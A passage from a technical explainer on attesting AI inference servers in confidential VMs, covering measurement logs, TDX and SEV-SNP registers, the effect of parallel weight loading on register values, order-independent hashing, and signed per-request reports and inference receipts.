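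To load an adapter, the inference server would read the file into memory, hash it, send the agent an entry with the digest and scale setting, wait for confirmation, and only then apply the adapter. As in dstack, the agent doesn't check that the digest belongs to a real file.

The operator has to turn on two options:

- The setting `agent.guest_components_rest_api=all` on the guest's kernel command line makes the interface available to workloads.
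- A section called `[eventlog_config]` in the agent's own configuration enables the log and can select the register. The operator can supply it through Init-Data, a set of configuration files that the host passes to the guest at launch.

A verifier should check both options before drawing conclusions from a missing entry. If the operator never enabled the log, a missing entry for a second adapter does not show that the adapter was not loaded. The guest's boot measurements include the command line, and HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID holds the hash of the Init-Data, so the verifier can compare both with approved values.

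The agent sends the log to Trustee, the project's verification and key service, which compares it with the hardware's evidence. Trustee can then release decryption keys only to guests whose logs are acceptable. On SEV-SNP, the agent needs a vTPM for this.

### If an attacker takes over the measuring program

All these designs assume that the measuring program still works as intended. If an attacker takes it over after start-up, entries made before the takeover remain valid, but later ones may be false or missing.

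The log doesn't show where the reliable part ends, because false entries look like all the others. Saved quotes help only a little, because a quote from noon proves only that certain entries existed by noon. If the break-in happened at ten, the entries from the two hours before the quote are in doubt. The attacker also keeps any keys that the guest received at start-up, even if the key server refuses all later requests.

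Running the measurer as a separate service protects it from a compromised inference server, but not from a compromised kernel. Two designs from 2026 are meant to provide stronger separation.

### Measuring from a higher privilege level

Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, put the measurer in the SVSM, whose memory an SEV-SNP guest's kernel can't access.

When a program starts or loads a shared library, the kernel pauses and sends the SVSM a request. The SVSM reads the executable code from the guest's memory, computes its digest and looks it up in a signed policy. It then writes an entry in its own log, extends PCR 16 of the vTPM with a hash of that entry, and tells the kernel whether to continue. Because the SVSM hashes the code in memory, the host can't give it one version of a file to measure and run another.

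The design also covers a third route, in which a program loads data into non-executable memory and makes it executable later. PS-UIE blocks that change if the memory doesn't come from a file. This stops a common form of attack but could also break inference servers that generate and run processor code as they work.

Mao and Chang built a prototype with about 4,100 lines of code in the Linux kernel and 2,500 in the SVSM. They ran it on a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 and 256 gigabytes of memory, and compared the same guest with PS-UIE turned off, with it only measuring, and with it enforcing its policy. A fourth configuration added a "fast path", a compact filter in the kernel that rejects files that are certainly not on the approved list. The code in the tests ranged from 4 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

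| Operation | Slowdown when enforcing | Slowdown with the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program, 4 KB | 1.11 times | 1.08 times |
| Start a program, 1 MB | 9.19 times | 8.49 times |
| Load one library | 1.71 to 3.29 times | 1.22 to 1.98 times |
| Load 16 libraries | 2.54 to 2.60 times | 1.30 to 1.33 times |

A ninefold slowdown matters little for the agent server, which starts its programs once and then runs for days, but it matters more for an agent that starts a new tool for every request. The fast path won't help much in either case, because it only speeds up rejections, and an approved file still has to go to the SVSM.

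PS-UIE protects the measurements and the log from a compromised kernel, but it relies on the kernel to report every event. A compromised kernel could skip the request and run the code anyway. Ordinary TPM rules also let software reset PCR 16 at any time, so the vTPM has to prevent the kernel from doing this. Otherwise, the kernel could rebuild the register to match a false log.

The larger limitation for AI servers is that PS-UIE measures executable code but not data. The processor treats weights, tokenizers, prompts and Python source files as data. PS-UIE can confirm that the approved loader is running, but the loader must still measure the weights.

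### Measuring from a kernel module

EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues propose, is aimed at a different insider, the Kubernetes administrator. Many companies manage containers with Kubernetes, and its administrators can open a command line inside a running container, even one in a confidential VM. Memory encryption doesn't stop them because they enter through the guest's own software.

EnclaveX therefore gives secrets to individual applications instead of the whole guest. At start-up, a kernel module in the guest requests a check of the GPU and sends the evidence for the guest and the GPU to a separate verification service, which runs in its own protected memory. If the service accepts both, it gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application and signs the hash. The service releases decryption keys only to an application with an approved hash. The guest's kernel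 also has memory dumps turned off so that an administrator can't copy the keys from the application's memory.

Encrypting the weights with a method that detects changes can tie them to the application without recording their digest. Only an approved application can decrypt them, and nobody without the key can substitute other weights. But a customer who wants to know which weights the operator encrypted still needs a digest.

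The researchers tested EnclaveX on an Intel TDX server with an H200 GPU. They compared an ordinary virtual machine (VM), a confidential VM with the GPU in confidential mode, and the same confidential VM with EnclaveX. In the throughput tests, each request had 128 input tokens (units of text) and 128 output tokens, and the server processed between 1 and 64 requests at once.

EnclaveX added no measurable overhead to the confidential VM. The confidential VM and GPU themselves had a throughput overhead of 62.8% for the smallest batches and 35.0% for the largest. The delay before the first token rose by 38.3% for short inputs and 11.2% for long ones. The researchers attribute the overhead to encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, which matter less when the GPU does more work per transfer.

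They also timed 100 attestations. Checking the guest and the GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and checking the application added 0.015 seconds, or about 1.3%. The added time had a standard deviation of 0.151 seconds, ten times its average. It would probably be longer for a real AI server, because the test application did nothing except exit, and a large inference server would take longer to hash. The researchers ran every service on one machine to avoid network delays, and skipped Intel's signature check because their processors were pre-production.

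EnclaveX separates the measurer from the applications and from the Kubernetes administrator, but not from the guest's kernel. The measuring module and its signing key are in kernel memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel can sign the approved application's hash for any program, and the verification service will release the keys.

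## Why loading a model in pieces changes the register value

When several workers load weight files at once, the measurements can reach the register in a different order each time the server starts. The final register value depends on that order, so it can change even when the server loads exactly the approved files and measures each one correctly. In the toy register, swapping two entries changed the final value from 8 to 68.

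Suppose eight workers each hash one of the agent server's weight files, and each extends RTMR3 as soon as it finishes. Any of the eight can finish first, any of the remaining seven can finish second, and so on. The number of possible orders is

8! = 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320

Each order of the eight files gives its own final value, and all 40,320 values are valid. A verifier without a log could try them all, since a laptop needs about a second for that many hashes. With 30 files, there are about 2.7 × 10^32 orders, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about eight quadrillion years.

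### How inference servers read weight files

The open-source inference server SGLang reads weight files with a pool of eight threads by default, according to its *model loading* documentation. With eight files, all of them can be in progress at once, so they can finish in any of 40,320 orders.

A smaller pool allows fewer orders. vLLM, another open-source inference server, has an optional multi-threaded loader with four workers by default. If the workers take files from the list in order, only the four files in progress can finish next. For eight files, that allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 6,144 orders. A smaller pool doesn't help much with larger models, since 30 files and eight workers still allow about 3 × 10^24 orders.

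vLLM's standard loader goes through the files one at a time, sorted by number, but even this doesn't guarantee a fixed order of measurement. If the files are on a network filesystem and fit in memory, vLLM also starts background threads that read them ahead of the loader. IMA measures a file when any program opens it, so these threads can determine the order of the log entries. SGLang has a similar option. Turning it on disables the thread pool by default, but four read-ahead threads per process then open the files instead.

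Even if the threads open the files in order, IMA adds each file's entry only after hashing the file, so it can add a small file's entry before that of a large file opened earlier.

The set of log entries can also vary, because vLLM can skip weight files that contain nothing the server needs. One filter opens every file to read the names of the weights inside, so IMA would log even the files that the server then skips. Another filter looks up the names in an index, so the skipped files may never appear in the log. A verifier that expects all eight entries needs to know which settings the server uses.

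### Unpredictable registers in IMA

IMA had this problem long before anyone used it for language models. Sassu (2018) explained in *Simple RA Protocol* that nobody can predict IMA's register because it depends on which files programs run and when, and on files whose contents change. In *IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) PCR 10 never the same*, a Gentoo Linux user, ben (2021), reported as a bug that PCR 10 was different at every boot even though the files and their hashes were identical. Another user replied that PCR 10 is useful for checking a log but not for sealing, which ties an encrypted key to exact register values.

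In August 2023, when kernel developers were discussing snapshots of the IMA log, Ken Goldman called sealing to IMA's registers "futile" because Linux starts many programs in parallel, and "the IMA PCR is unpredictable even when valid". Dr. Greg (2023), in *IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, agreed and added that measuring a workload can itself change the order of events the next time, because hashing a file takes time on the first run but later runs can use a stored digest.

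Suppose the operator seals a customer database's key to the register value that one particular loading order produces. If all orders are equally likely, the TPM will release the key on about one boot in 40,320. On every other boot, the database will stay locked even though nothing is wrong with the server. Sealing the key to registers that reach their final values before parallel loading starts is safer. The operator can also have a key server read the log and decide whether to release the key.

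A predictable value would still be useful because a server could seal a private key to it and use that key for encrypted connections. A customer who connected successfully would then know that the server was in an approved state without checking a log. Sassu (2023), in *Add TSEM specific documentation*, describes a design for this called DIGLIM. The kernel measures a list of approved file digests instead of each file that programs open. Opening a listed file doesn't change the register, but opening an unlisted one does, and the key then stays unavailable until the machine restarts.

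As Sassu acknowledges, the register no longer shows which listed files were opened, or in what order. If the list contains both the current adapter and last month's, a verifier can't tell which one the agent server loaded. Multiple lists can also arrive in a varying order, so Sassu (2024) proposed in *digest cache* that the kernel read them all in advance in a fixed order. Sassu's patch for the openEuler distribution gave these measurements their own PCR.

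### Values that differ by design

Some registers would vary even if every file arrived in the same order. According to Phala, RTMR3 in dstack includes an identifier unique to each guest. An operator running 100 identical copies of the agent server will therefore see 100 different values in RTMR3. Removing the identifier would make the values easier to compare, but the register would no longer show which copy had answered.

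### Checking the entries instead of the final value

The verifier can replay the log to confirm that it matches the register, and then base its decision on the entries alone. For the agent server, it could require that:

- the approved inference server's entry comes before any weights
- each of the eight approved weight digests appears exactly once, in any order
- no other weights appear
- the `Ready` entry comes after all eight.

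*Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) supports this approach. If a verifier needs some measurements to come before others, it should accept every sequence that meets that requirement. The same method works for the identifier in dstack, because a rule can accept any identifier while requiring the right configuration hash. dstack's newer log format allows a simpler form of this, a policy on single events.

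This is usually the best choice for an existing server because it requires no changes there. But every verifier needs the log and software that can interpret its entries. The operator can't publish a single expected value, and a TPM can't apply such rules as a condition for releasing a key.

### Extending in a fixed order

The operator can have the server load and measure one file at a time, but this makes start-up slower. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, took about 55 seconds to load without parallel loading and about 30 seconds with it. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* says that a loader reading a single stream leaves most of a parallel filesystem's bandwidth unused.

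However, a loader can read files in order and still be fast. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes an Alibaba inference engine that loads everything from one file before it starts the next. This approach replaced one in which every process read all the files to extract its own share of the weights. The engine is fast because it divides the reading among processes and overlaps it with communication between them.

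A recording service can also let the workers finish in any order and hold back digests that arrive early. Suppose they finish in the order 3, 1, 7, 2, 5, 8, 4, 6:

| File that finishes | Digests the service sends to the register |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 1 | 1 |
| 7 | None |
| 2 | 2, then 3 |
| 5 | None |
| 8 | None |
| 4 | 4, then 5 |
| 6 | 6, then 7, then 8 |

The register receives the digests in numerical order, and the workers never wait for one another, but there is a delay between hashing a file and recording it. If the server crashes before file 6 finishes, the register will not include files 7 and 8, even if workers have already hashed them. The server should therefore not use any of the weights until the service has recorded all eight files.

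IMA can't hold entries back in this way, but the operator can run a small program that opens the eight files in order before the inference server starts. IMA skips files that it has already measured, so the server's parallel workers add no further entries for them. This takes 80 seconds with ordinary hashing at the disk speed assumed earlier, and almost no time with fs-verity digests. Other programs can still add entries between those for the weight files, so the value of PCR 10 remains unpredictable.

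### A sorted manifest for the eight files

If the order of the weight files doesn't matter, the server can hash them in parallel, sort the results and extend the register once. In a Linux shell, it looks like this:

```
cd /models
ls weights-?-of-8.safetensors | xargs -P 8 -n 1 sha256sum > /run/finished.txt
LC_ALL=C sort -k 2 /run/finished.txt > /run/manifest.txt
sha384sum /run/manifest.txt
```

The second line starts eight hashing programs at once, and each adds its result to a file when it finishes. The third line sorts the results by file name, and `LC_ALL=C` keeps the order independent of the machine's language settings. The table shows invented digests for two start-ups.

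| Line | Monday's results, as they arrive | Wednesday's results, as they arrive | Manifest on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File 3, a41c… | File 2, b93a… | File 1, 5e07… |
| 2 | File 1, 5e07… | File 1, 5e07… | File 2, b93a… |
| 3 | File 7, f115… | File 3, a41c… | File 3, a41c… |
| 4 | File 2, b93a… | File 6, 72e8… | File 4, 0d6f… |
| 5 | File 5, c09a… | File 4, 0d6f… | File 5, c09a… |
| 6 | File 8, 38bd… | File 5, c09a… | File 6, 72e8… |
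| 7 | File 4, 0d6f… | File 8, 38bd… | File 7, f115… |
| 8 | File 6, 72e8… | File 7, f115… | File 8, 38bd… |

Each line of the manifest has 93 bytes: 64 hexadecimal characters, two spaces, a file name of 26 characters and a line feed. The manifest therefore has 744 bytes on both days, and they are the same 744 bytes. If RTMR3 starts at zero and receives nothing else, its value will be

RTMR3 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes || SHA-384(manifest))

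The operator can compute this value in advance and publish it. The manifest pairs each digest with a name, so the value also changes if someone swaps the contents of two files. A sorted list of digests without names would be the same after the swap.

The register contains nothing about the weights until the slowest worker finishes, so the server must refuse requests until then. If the value is wrong, the verifier needs the manifest to find which file differs. The commands above also read the files separately from the inference server, whereas a real loader should hash the copies in memory that it will use.

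A Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that dm-verity uses, also produces one value that doesn't depend on which worker finishes first. For eight files, the software hashes the digests in four pairs, hashes those results in two pairs, and hashes the last two to get the root. A verifier can check the fifth file with three other digests, whereas a manifest requires all seven others. The difference in the number of digests is small for eight files but becomes large for millions of blocks.

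Trees also let many processors hash one model in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, which has over 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Their fastest tree design on a GPU was mostly 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions. *Sentry* hashes the weights in GPU memory rather than the original files, so the tree's root won't match the file digest a publisher lists. In a confidential VM, the verifier would also have to trust the GPU to compute the hash correctly.

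### Separate registers for variable entries

*TPMSpy* (2026), which examines how software uses TPMs during boot, notes that swapping the order of two extensions changes a PCR's value if both extend that PCR, but has no effect if they extend different PCRs. The operator can therefore keep fixed start-up entries in one register and put instance identifiers or later adapters in another. A verifier can then compare the first register with a constant, and the TPM can release keys based on that register's value.

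IMA supports this with the policy option `pcr=`, which sends a rule's measurements to a chosen register. According to the IMA documentation, entries for all registers still go into a single log, so the verifier replays the log the same way.

Separate registers work better for keeping different kinds of entries apart than for parallel loading, because each of the eight weight files would need its own register and few registers are free. The virtual registers that Xing suggested for TDX don't help, because RTMR3 still combines all their entries.

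Using separate registers also loses evidence of the order in which components were measured. If the weights go into one PCR and the system prompt into another, someone can swap their entries in the log without changing the register values that replay produces. *Principles of Layered Attestation* looks for a way to restore this evidence while still controlling which component can extend which register.

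### A hash that ignores order

The software must keep all the digests until the end to produce a sorted manifest. This is inconvenient for training data, which may have many millions of records. Training programs usually read records in a random order that changes from run to run, often from a disk that the host controls.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result for the same collection of records in any order. PAL\*M is a system for producing signed evidence about training, evaluation and other operations on AI models. Its hash multiplies numbers together instead of chaining them:

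MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) mod q

Here M is the collection, b is a record, M_b is the number of times b appears, and q is a large prime. The function h turns each record into a number below q, and ∏ means multiplying the results for all the records. For example, if q is 97 and three records have the values 12, 45 and 7, their product leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97, whatever order they are multiplied in. The program needs to store only the running product.

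Order can still matter if the host interferes. Suppose the training program requests record 2 and the host returns record 5, and vice versa. The product would be the same, but the program would have trained on the data in an order that the host chose, which can affect properties such as the model's fairness. PAL\*M therefore joins each record to the requested index before hashing it. Swapped records then give different numbers, so the final product is wrong. The program can still request the records in any order.

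The product is secure only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy for small primes. The researchers therefore used a 2,048-bit prime, and calculations with such large numbers are slow. Measuring a record took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program did with it afterwards.

Each experiment on the design ran five times in an Intel TDX guest with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and the results were averaged. The table shows results for BookCorpus, a dataset of 74 million text records.

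| Operation | Time without measurement | Time with multiset hash | Overhead as a share of the longer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.6% |
| Preprocessing 1% of the dataset | 236.1 seconds | 378.6 seconds | 37.6% |
| Computing statistics on the dataset | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 42.5% |

The percentages are smaller than they would be under the usual definition of overhead, which compares against runs without measurement. By that definition, the three operations took about 6%, 60% and 74% longer. Training slowed down the least because it spent about 43 milliseconds computing on each record, while the statistics needed less than 4. When the dataset fitted in protected memory and the program could hash it once in the ordinary way, measurement and attestation took less than 0.5% of the total time in all three cases.

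The researchers also tried a version based on elliptic curves, and it reduced the measurement overhead for the statistics by 47%. Its running time depends on the data and could reveal something about the data, so they recommend it only for public datasets.

Either version requires the program to read every record exactly once. A program that reads only part of the dataset can use a Merkle tree instead. If a dataset's publisher lists an ordinary hash, PAL\*M can also produce signed evidence that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same data. Producing this evidence took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus.

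Gan and Ghodsi use sums instead of products for shuffled datasets, and offer the same method for model weights. They split each 64-byte digest into 16-bit numbers and add the corresponding numbers, dropping any carry. For weights, they join each block to its index, for the same reason PAL\*M does. Sums are much faster to compute than products, but a 64-byte sum is probably too short for a large model. An attacker who can make harmless changes to many blocks can search an enormous number of combinations for one with the approved sum, a weakness that a Merkle tree doesn't have.

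Chantasantitam and colleagues propose multiset hashing for model weights that stay on disk because the weights don't fit in GPU memory, but they tested it only on datasets. It would work for the agent server's eight files, but a sorted manifest serves the same purpose with standard hash functions, and eight SHA-256 digests total only 256 bytes. The multiset hash is also 256 bytes, so the server would have to hash it again to fit it into a register. Applying it to every 4,096-byte block of the weights would be far too slow, because the 39 million blocks would take a single processor core about 27 hours at 2.5 milliseconds each.

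## Prompts and requests in signed reports

Every customer of the agent server depends on the same weights and system prompt, so the weights and the prompt need only one register entry each. A request concerns only the customer who sent it, and a busy server receives millions. Software therefore usually puts evidence about a particular answer in the report data, or signs the evidence with a key that the report data identifies.

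### Why requests don't suit a shared register

An operator who changes the system prompt ten times in a month adds ten entries to RTMR3. Every customer can easily download these entries, and needs all ten to see which instructions the server has loaded.

Suppose the server also extends RTMR3 with a digest of every request and handles 50 requests per second. The log then grows by 4.32 million entries a day. At 150 bytes each, four days of entries take up about 2.6 gigabytes.

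A customer who sent one request in those four days needs the whole log, because replay fails if any entry is missing. The other entries show how busy the server was and may let the customer guess what other people asked.

The customer could shorten the replay by getting one quote just before the request and another just after it, though other customers' requests could still fall between the two. If the server produces a quote for each request anyway, it can put the digests in that quote's report data instead of the register.

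In the design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the launch measurement covers the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template, which are the same for all applicants. For each proposal, software in the confidential VM hashes the full model input and the output, and signs these digests together with digests of the submitted file and its cleaned-up text.

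### Fitting many values into 64 bytes

Linux accepts any content in `inblob`, the file for report data, but the kernel documentation page *configfs tsm report* recommends including a nonce.

For one answer from the agent server, a customer might want the report to cover a nonce and the digests of the model manifest, the prompt and the response. At 32 bytes each, these values take up 128 bytes. The server can reduce them to 64 with a single hash, as the SVSM does with its nonce and manifest:

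REPORT_DATA = SHA-512(label || nonce || model || prompt || response)

The label is a fixed text, such as "agent-server inference v1". It stops anyone from presenting a report made for another purpose, such as certifying a key, as a report about an answer. If a value can vary in length, the software should put the length before it to show where the value ends, as log formats do for names.

The server also has to send the customer any inputs the customer doesn't already have. In *Proposal to Carry Raw Report Data in TEEP Protocol messages*, Takayama suggested a standard field for these inputs in an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) protocol for managing software in protected environments. Takayama's team ran into the problem while using reports from Intel and AMD processors.

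A server that handles several requests at once also has to keep their report data separate. If two threads use the same directory of the Linux interface, one can overwrite the other's `inblob` before the kernel produces the report. A program can detect this by checking the `generation` file, where the kernel keeps a count of writes, or prevent it by giving each thread its own directory.

### A new report for each request

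In the more direct method, the processor's signature covers each answer separately:

1. The customer sends a prompt and a random nonce.
2. The server runs the model and holds back the response.
3. Guest software hashes the prompt and the response, looks up the digest of the model manifest, and computes the report data.
4. It requests a report from the hardware.
5. It sends the customer the response, the report, the model digest and the event log.
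6. The customer checks the signature, launch digest and registers, hashes its own copies of the prompt and response, and recomputes the report data.

If the operator's software changes the response after step 4, the customer's result in step 6 won't match. The customer also has to know exactly which bytes the server hashed. If the server hashes the model's full input, including the system prompt and template markers, a customer who has only the question can't reproduce the digest.

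Customers who want to keep a prompt secret need a report that identifies the server's encryption key before they send the prompt. They need this even if every answer comes with its own report, because that report arrives after they have sent the prompt to a server they haven't checked.

Producing a report for every request also adds work. On TDX, each report must go through the host to the Quoting Enclave, and the host can delay it. Reports may also get larger. Kuppuswamy (2026), in *virt*, proposed raising Linux's limit on report size to 16 megabytes as attestation moves towards new formats and signatures that resist quantum computers.

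### One report for a key

The cheaper method uses the hardware's signature once, to vouch for a key:

1. The guest generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It requests a report whose report data contains the public key or its hash.
3. The customer checks the report and confirms that it covers this public key.
4. The guest uses the private key in every later exchange, without requesting another report.

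RA-TLS (remote attestation with TLS) applies this to encrypted connections, and the key in the report is the one that the server uses to identify itself. In dstack, according to zkSecurity, the guest puts the quote and the event log into custom fields of its TLS certificate. The customer's software receives them when it connects, and checks them in this order:

1. It checks the certificate's signatures back to an issuer that it trusts.
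2. It extracts the quote and the event log.
3. It checks Intel's signature on the quote.
4. It replays the log and compares the results with RTMR0 to RTMR3.
5. It checks that the report data matches the certificate's public key.

The last check prevents the relay attack that BlindLlama's certificate hash guarded against, by detecting when someone has copied a genuine quote into a certificate for a different key.

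RA-TLS protects a conversation but doesn't let the customer prove to anyone else what the server said. After the handshake, both sides encrypt and authenticate messages with shared keys, so the customer could have forged the server's messages. To give the customer evidence that an auditor can check later, the server has to sign a statement about each exchange with a private key that only it has. This statement can contain the same nonce and digests as the report data in the first method.

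Sardar (2026) links attested TLS to an IETF working group called SEAT and points to a formal analysis of such protocols.

### What the two methods show about time and the model

| | New report for each request | One report for a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware signs | A hash of the values for this request | A hash of the public key |
| Register values in the report | From just after the response | From when the guest requested the report |
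| What a customer's nonce proves | The hardware signed after the customer sent the nonce | Someone with the private key signed after the customer sent the nonce |
| Who vouches for the model digest | Guest software | Guest software |
| If an attacker copies the guest's signing key | The reports don't depend on such a key | The attacker can sign false statements on any machine |
| Work for each request | A hardware report | An ordinary signature |

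Suppose the server gets a report for its key on Monday and loads a new adapter on Wednesday. A customer who connects on Thursday and receives Monday's report sees register values from before the change. If the server got a new report for each request, Thursday's report would reflect the adapter, provided the guest software had recorded it.

A server that uses a key can reduce this gap by requesting a new report for the same key whenever a customer sends a nonce, or by generating a new key after every model change and deleting the old one. Keeping one report for months is riskier because the TLS handshake shows that whoever has the private key is online now, but not that the key is still only inside the guest. Missing freshness was also a finding at WhatsApp.

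In both methods, the model digest is only as reliable as the guest software that supplies it, so the customer still has to check the launch digest and registers.

A nonce also shows only the customer who chose it that a report is recent. An auditor who reads the record a year later can't tell when the customer chose the nonce. The grant evaluation design therefore adds a timestamp from an outside authority. The timestamp shows that the digest it covers existed by a certain time, but not how long before then the model ran.

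### PAL\*M's protocol and its proof

PAL\*M, the system that uses a multiset hash for shuffled training data, can also produce evidence about individual answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues define this evidence as digests of the query, model, tokenizer and response, plus the GPU's own attestation. For a chat session, they add a digest of the history, because earlier messages affect later answers.

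The protocol separates the party who requests the computation from the party who checks the evidence. A company could request an inference and later show the result to a regulator who never contacted the server:

1. The host launches the PAL\*M guest, and the TDX module measures its image.
2. The requester sends the name of the operation, a challenge such as a nonce, and the inputs or instructions for finding them.
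3. The host saves this data to disk, and the guest loads it into protected memory.
4. The guest measures the inputs, runs the operation with the GPU, and measures the outputs.
5. It prepares report data from the operation's name, the challenge and all the measurements.
6. The TDX module returns an internal report, which carries a code that only the processor can compute.
7. The Quoting Enclave checks that code and signs the quote.
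8. The requester passes the quote to the verifier, along with the output unless it is confidential.

The host handles the data in step 3, but the guest measures only what has reached protected memory. If the host replaces the query on disk, the quote will contain the replacement's digest. The paper describes the report data as the values joined end to end. Four SHA-256 digests alone take up 128 bytes, which is more than the report data field can hold, so the software has to hash them together first.

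The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways to attack a protocol. Tamarin treats messages as symbols and assumes that nobody can break the cryptography itself. The attacker in the model can read, change, replay and invent messages. The researchers used 13 lemmas (smaller statements to prove) to establish three properties:

- The measurements match the inputs and outputs of the requested operation.
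- The quote matches the expected guest image and results.
- Any quote that passes verification came from the expected Quoting Enclave, and nobody forged the report behind it.

Tamarin confirmed all three. The proof covers the protocol but not the Python code that implements it. It also treats the guest and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't cover attacks in which the host assigns a different GPU. The threat model excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing.

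### The cost of hashing the model for every answer

For the inference tests, the researchers used the same TDX and H100 setup as for the datasets, with questions from CoQA, a collection of conversations about short stories. The session test had 50 prompts, five from each of ten stories. The baseline was the same setup without PAL\*M's measurements.

| Model | Test | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time | Hashing time |
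|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 GB | Single inference | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 28.77 s | 27.17 s |
| Gemma-3-4B, 8 GB | Single inference | 22.09 s | 40.55 s | 18.46 s | 16.27 s |
| Phi-4-Mini, 7.15 GB | Single inference | 13.40 s | 29.94 s | 16.54 s | 14.59 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 GB | 50-prompt session | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 29.17 s | 28.25 s |
| Gemma-3-4B, 8 GB | 50-prompt session | 471.22 s | 489.69 s | 18.47 s | 17.47 s |
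| Phi-4-Mini, 7.15 GB | 50-prompt session | 232.70 s | 249.37 s | 16.67 s | 15.66 s |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M's overhead is 46% to 66% for a single inference and 4% to 11% for a session. As with their dataset results, these figures are shares of the total time with PAL\*M. Compared with the time without PAL\*M, a single inference took 84% to 198% longer and a session 4% to 13% longer. Llama's single inference took about three times as long.

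Hashing accounts for 88% to 97% of the added time in every row. Almost all of that hashing time must have been spent on the model, because going from one prompt to 50 added only about a second of hashing, and the time increases with the model's size at roughly 2 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, hashing the agent server's 160 gigabytes would take about five minutes per request.

A server that hashed the model once at start-up would avoid nearly all of this. Subtracting the hashing time leaves 1.6 to 2.2 seconds for a single inference, or 10% to 15% of the baseline. Producing the quote and the GPU's attestation took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds of that.

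### The Trusted Model Environment, September 2026

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system, TME, that combines start-up hashing with a signing key. It is meant for people who want a model to compare or search their private data without showing it to one another. The guest generates a key pair in protected memory and uses one hardware attestation to certify the key. It then signs a series of linked statements:

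- The model statement contains the digest of the base weights and adapter.
- Each input statement contains the digest of one person's private input.
- The inference statement contains a hash of the system prompt, the output and the two earlier kinds of statement.

A verifier can follow the inference statement back to the model statement and compare the digest there with the expected one. Every statement also includes a nonce.

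A second model checks the first model's output for private information and rewrites it if necessary, so the text the customer receives may differ from that output. TME signs separate statements for the check and the rewrite. Without them, if a customer hashed rewritten text, the hash wouldn't match the inference statement.

The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TDX with an H100. The start-up measurement took 58 to 65 seconds on average in the first of their three applications. In a test where two to six people compared private sets, attestation took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per person with hardware reports and 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds with the guest's own key. Generating a single answer took about 2 to 3 seconds, so either method adds little delay once the weights have a stored digest.

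TME can also cover several people's results with one hardware report. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan each get an answer. The guest hashes each person's question and answer, arranges the four digests in a hash tree, and requests a report for the root. Carol can check her answer against the report with Dan's digest and the combined digest for Alice and Bob. With a thousand people, she would need only about ten other digests. If a register held one entry per request instead, she would need everyone's entries.

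### The Attested Inference Receipt, July 2026

A customer's software can't check a signed statement unless it knows the format. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes one in a draft submitted to the IETF. Each receipt covers one request to one model, and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones:

| Fields | What a customer can check |
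|---|---|
| Issuer, time, receipt ID, format identifier | That the format is right and the ID is new, but the time comes from the server's clock |
| Nonce (optional) | That it is the nonce the customer sent |
| Model name and version | Nothing, because the operator chooses them |
| Model hash, and how the server computed it (optional) | That the hash matches a known model |
| Request hash and response hash | That they match the customer's own copies |
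| Hash of the attestation report | That it matches the report the customer obtained |
| Register values | That they match the values in that report |
| Policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | Nothing beyond the server's own statement |

Tsyrulnikov warns that the model hash doesn't by itself prove that the server loaded or ran the model. Likewise, the request and response hashes identify two texts but don't prove that the model generated the second from the first. Even if the operator is honest, the server may run something slightly different from the files it hashed, for example if it reduces the precision of the weights after loading them.

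On TDX, the draft puts a SHA-512 hash in the report data. The hash covers the key that signs receipts, a separate key for encrypted connections, a nonce and several labels. With the draft's example labels and no optional evidence, the hash input is 156 bytes long. The server may use the receipt key only to sign receipts, so that nobody can pass off a signature from another protocol as a receipt signature.

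A customer should also decide in advance which registers a receipt has to include. The draft makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, although these registers often identify the operating system and the application. If a dishonest server leaves them out, every remaining value can still match the report. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires a verifier checking for a particular workload to reject any receipt that lacks the registers identifying that workload.

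The attestation report usually dates from start-up, so a receipt doesn't prove when the inference took place. A set of receipts also doesn't prove that the server issued one for every request. The sequence numbers are only informational, because a compromised server can write any number. A public log could show when someone submitted a receipt, but it couldn't reveal unsubmitted receipts.

The reference software is still a demonstration. It performs the full check on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a different kind of protected environment. On TDX, its receipts refer to a report from start-up, while a separate report covers the signing key. The draft requires a single report to cover both, so for now the draft treats the TDX receipts as signed application logs rather than proof of where the inference ran. The software has also produced a receipt on a machine with an H100, but that receipt does not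 record whether the GPU was in confidential mode.

### Which program filled in the report data

A report can identify the guest's software without identifying the program that supplied the 64 bytes of report data. Suppose the agent server's guest also runs a monitoring tool with access to `inblob`. An attacker who takes over this tool can generate a key, put its hash in the report data, and obtain a genuine report. Because the boot registers still have their approved values, a verifier may accept the attacker's key as the inference server's.

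By itself, an IMA log can show that the approved inference server started, but not that the server requested the report or has the private key. The monitoring tool could send the same log with its own key.

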